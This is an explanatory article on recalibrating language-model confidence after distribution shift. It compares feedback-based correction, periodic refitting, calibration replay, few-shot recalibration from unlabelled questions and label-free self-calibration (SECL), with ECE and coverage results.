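These results require a random sample. If accuracy is 80% and users report half of the wrong answers but confirm only a tenth of the right ones, about 44% of the labels will mark an answer as correct, and more traffic will not change that. Weighting each label by the inverse of its reporting rate recovers the 80% accuracy, but this requires knowing the rates, and they may drift too.

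### Feedback only on the chosen model

A system that asks several models the same question may check only the answer it uses. Armstrong simulated this by letting MARGIN learn only from the outcome of the most confident model on each task. After the shift from HumanEval to BigCodeBench, ECE was 46.48 points, compared with 12.99 when MARGIN received feedback on every model. After the question-answering shift from MMLU to MMLU-Pro, it was 9.05 points, compared with 2.85 with full feedback. Under mild shifts, ECE did not clearly change.

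The error rises because MARGIN's averages discount old outcomes only when new ones arrive, so models that the system rarely chooses keep their corrections from before the shift. Its rule for blending a band's correction with the model's overall one doesn't help, because both become outdated.

The shortage of labels alone could explain the size of the increase. If nine models share the checks equally, as in the earlier sweep of smoothing rates, each gets labels for a ninth of its answers. This is like dividing α by nine, to 0.0044. For a 65-point drop in accuracy, the formula for abrupt shifts then gives an average lag of 49 points. Armstrong's sweep is consistent with this explanation. With full feedback and α = 0.005, ECE was 47.1 points on BigCodeBench and 9.6 on MMLU-Pro, close to the results for selected feedback. On the two mild shifts, the same cut in α raised ECE by 3.0 and 4.3 points,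 but both 95% intervals included zero.

Choosing models by corrected confidence can also hide improvements. Suppose model A is right 70% of the time and has a corrected confidence of 0.7. An update raises model B's accuracy from 50% to 90%, but its corrected confidence is still 0.5. The system keeps choosing A, so it collects no labels that would show B's improvement. If it also checked B on one task in ten, B's average would pass 0.7 after about 17 checks, or 170 tasks.

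Armstrong did not test any remedies. Random checks would solve model B's problem, but they would not have prevented most of the error on BigCodeBench, where nine models would still share one label per task. Raising α to 0.32 would cut the average lag there from 49 to 14 points but introduce 20 points of noise. For code, the simplest solution may be to run the tests on every model's program, since the models have already written them. Where that is too expensive, a drop among the checked models could be used to lower the corrections of the others, if the shift affects all of them similarly. MARGIN already gives a newly added model the average correction of the existing ones, but a model that leaves and returns keeps its old correction.

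### Refitting from time to time

A service can also refit its map occasionally, instead of fitting it once or updating it after every outcome. If it collects *m* fresh labels at once, refits, and then leaves the map alone for *R* answers, the average error under steady drift is at most about δ*R*/2 + √(*v*/*m*). For the same number of labels per answer, the best interval gives the same bound as the best exponential average. With δ = 0.0001, *v* = 0.16 and labels for a fifth of the answers, the best schedule is 86 labels every 431 answers, which gives a bound of 6.5 points. The error is less even, however, because drift alone adds 4.3 points just before each refit, and after an abrupt shift the map stays wrong until the next one.

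When the provider changes the model, the service can get new correctness labels at once by running the new model on stored questions whose correct answers are on file. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, call their version of this method "calibration replay". They fine-tuned language models on one task after another, holding out 200 labelled examples of each task. After each round, they ran the current model on these examples and refitted a threshold for each task.

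The threshold controls prediction sets rather than a confidence. Each question's set contains every candidate answer that the model gives a high enough probability, and coverage is the share of sets that contain the right answer. For 90% coverage with 200 examples, the method scores each correct answer by its negative log-probability and uses the 181st smallest score as the cutoff. This guarantees at least 90% coverage on average if the new questions resemble the stored ones.

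The table shows how much coverage Llama-3 8B had lost by the end of a sequence that mixed several kinds of task.

| Threshold | Coverage loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Never refitted | 33.1 |
| Refitted on the latest task only | 12.8 |
| One temperature per task | 11.4 |
| Refitted on all tasks together | 5.6 |
| Refitted per task, 200 stored examples | 1.8 |
| Refitted per task, 1,000 fresh examples | 1.1 |

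Accuracy was a poor indicator of these losses. In another sequence, the same model lost 31 points of coverage but only 3 points of accuracy. A smaller model, Pythia-1.4B, fell from 87% to 34% coverage on one language task after training on an unrelated one, while its accuracy on the first task changed by 2 points.

Using only the latest task did worse than pooling all of them, so forgetting can make results worse. If users still bring old tasks, a correction that discards old outcomes loses information about those tasks. Keeping a separate average for each task avoids this, but each average then has fewer labels.

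The results don't carry over directly to ECE, because a lower cutoff on probability can restore coverage without correcting any confidence. Suppose a model gives its first choice a probability of 0.97 and is right 70% of the time. Adding the second choice to every prediction set may bring coverage to 90%, but the confidence is still 27 points too high. The same stored examples could also be used to refit a calibration map. With 200 labels at one confidence value and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the accuracy estimate would be 2.8 points. But stored questions reveal only changes in the model, so they wouldn't detect a shift toward harder questions from users.

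### Recalibrating from a few unlabelled questions

When the questions change, the opposite approach is needed, which is to keep the model fixed and estimate what users are now asking. In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) trained a second language model, LLaMA-7B, to read 20 unlabelled questions and predict how to correct the first model's confidence on questions of that kind.

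The researchers made the training data by combining labelled questions from many subjects into 20,000 random mixtures, such as 80% biology and 20% history. For each mixture, they calculated the first model's accuracy above each of several confidence thresholds. The second model learned to predict these accuracies from a sample of 20 questions. Its training penalized overestimates five times as heavily as underestimates.

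Subtraction turns the predictions into a calibration map. Suppose 80% of the 100 answers with confidence above 0.7 are right, and 90% of the 60 answers with confidence above 0.8 are right. The 40 answers between 0.7 and 0.8 then include 80 − 54 = 26 right ones, so their corrected confidence is 26/40 = 0.65.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 new mixtures from MMLU and from XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives average ECE in percentage points.

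| Correction | XNLI, PaLM2-Large | MMLU, PaLM2-Large | MMLU, LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 | 6.3 | 10.9 |
| One temperature for all mixtures | 5.7 | 6.3 | 9.9 |
| Temperature from 20 labelled answers | 9.4 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| Predicted from 20 unlabelled questions | 4.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| True accuracies of the mixture | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

Correcting confidence with 20 labelled answers from the new mixture made calibration worse than leaving it uncorrected. At 80% accuracy, an average of 20 outcomes is typically off by about 7 points, which is more than the 6-point error it was meant to correct on two of the three tests. If a shift left confidence 30 points too high, the same 20 labels would help a great deal. This may be why Afrin and Shihab found that a temperature fitted on only 16 new labels seldom did harm.

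Unlabelled questions can be more informative than labelled answers because the second model already has the first model's accuracy on each subject. In the earlier example with easy and hard questions, accuracy falls to 55%. An estimate of that accuracy from 20 labelled answers has a standard error of 11 points. The standard error is 4.5 points if the estimate instead uses the share of easy questions among 20 unlabelled ones, provided the second model can distinguish easy questions from hard ones.

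That knowledge goes out of date like any other fixed correction if the provider replaces the first model or its facts age. The test mixtures also came mostly from subjects in the training data. For XNLI, the researchers held out ten domains and used the predicted curve to choose a confidence threshold above which 90% of answers should be right. This threshold met the target in 74% of mixtures, compared with 63% for a threshold chosen from a single curve averaged over all the training data.

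### Adapting without any labels

A model's judgement of its answers can replace correctness labels entirely. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, use this judgement to retrain the model's stated confidence during deployment. Their method, SECL, has three steps.

1. A detector follows the entropy of the model's output, which is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens. It adds up how far entropy exceeds its running average, minus a tolerance of 0.05. When this sum has risen by more than 3 from its lowest point, the detector signals a shift and starts a burst of 50 questions.
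2. During the burst, an unmodified copy of the model judges whether each answer is true or false. Because models tend to agree with whatever answer they see, SECL compares the probability of "True" for the given answer with the probabilities for alternative answers. With a probability of 0.9 for the answer, 0.3 for each of four alternatives and the setting for Llama 3.2-3B, the result is 0.55.
3. If this self-judgement and the stated confidence differ by more than one tenth-wide bin, a small weight update moves the stated confidence towards the self-judgement. The target is at most 7.5 points away from the current value, so a confidence of 0.90 with a self-judgement of 0.30 gets a target of 0.825. The updates train only about 0.01% to 0.02% as many parameters as the model has.

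The researchers tested four small models on 2,000 questions, 500 each from GSM8K, MMLU, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. SECL lowered pooled ECE by 56% to 78% while updating on only 6% to 26% of the questions. The last two columns of the table average the four ECEs that the paper reports, one for each subject. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

| Model | Pooled ECE, stated | Pooled ECE, SECL | Mean by subject, stated | Mean by subject, SECL |
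|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 17.0 | 5.0 | 19.8 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 22.5 | 8.3 | 22.5 | 10.6 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 25.6 | 5.6 | 27.3 | 19.1 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 25.1 | 11.0 | 25.2 | 17.4 |

The improvement is only 30% to 60% when measured subject by subject, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the pooled figure. Gemma's pooled ECE is 5.6 points, but its error is 35.6 points on GSM8K and 21.0 on TruthfulQA.

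SECL also carries old corrections into new subjects, because its weight updates accumulate and nothing removes them. On ARC-Challenge, where stated confidence was already fairly accurate, SECL raised the ECE of all four models, for example from 10.8 to 19.8 points for Llama 3.1-8B. With the subjects in reverse order, calibration on ARC-Challenge improved for the three smaller models, but all four models had a higher pooled ECE across the whole stream than in the original order. For Llama 3.1-8B, the pooled ECE was 18.9 points, only slightly below the 22.5 points for its stated confidence.

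The detector can miss important shifts. Its sum grows only when entropy rises, so a shift that makes the model more certain of wrong answers would not start a burst. Elbadry and colleagues found that uncertainty measures identify outdated facts hardly better than chance, so the detector might also miss knowledge going out of date.

If the self-judgement becomes wrong after a shift, SECL trains the stated confidence towards the wrong value. SECL has no outcomes that would reveal the error, and the judge is a fixed copy of the model, so it doesn't improve with time. Gemma answered only 18.6% of the GSM8K questions correctly, and its self-judgement on them had an ECE of 39.5 points, which probably explains why SECL left such a large error on that subject. For Qwen 2.5-3B, the self-judgement had an ECE of at least 25.7 points at every setting tested, compared with 24.7 for stated confidence,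 so it was not a useful training target.

Training can leave a model much worse calibrated than the signal it was trained on. Hedna and colleagues replaced Llama 3.2-3B's self-judgement with agreement among ten sampled answers as the training signal. Agreement had an ECE of 9.3 points, compared with 17.0 for the model's stated confidence, yet training towards it raised the model's ECE to 43.2. The researchers attribute this to systematic overconfidence in the agreement scores. More questions don't guarantee better calibration either. On a stream of 4,000 questions, SECL lowered ECE for Llama 3.2-3B and Gemma but raised it for Phi, from 19.2 to 25.9 points.

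Even SECL depends on some labels in practice. Its temperature setting determines how sharply the self-judgement separates the answer from its alternatives, and the best value ranged from 0.7 to 3.0 across the four models. The researchers chose each model's temperature from preliminary runs. In each case, the chosen value had the lowest ECE of those they report, and computing ECE requires knowing which answers were right. At a temperature of 3.0 instead of 0.7, the self-judgement of Llama 3.2-3B had an ECE of 24.7 points, higher than the ECE of its stated confidence.

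A small random sample of labels could show whether the self-judgement still works after a shift. With 100 labelled answers, the difference between average self-judgement and accuracy has a standard error of at most about 5 points. That is enough to detect an overall error like Gemma's on GSM8K, but not a change of a few points.
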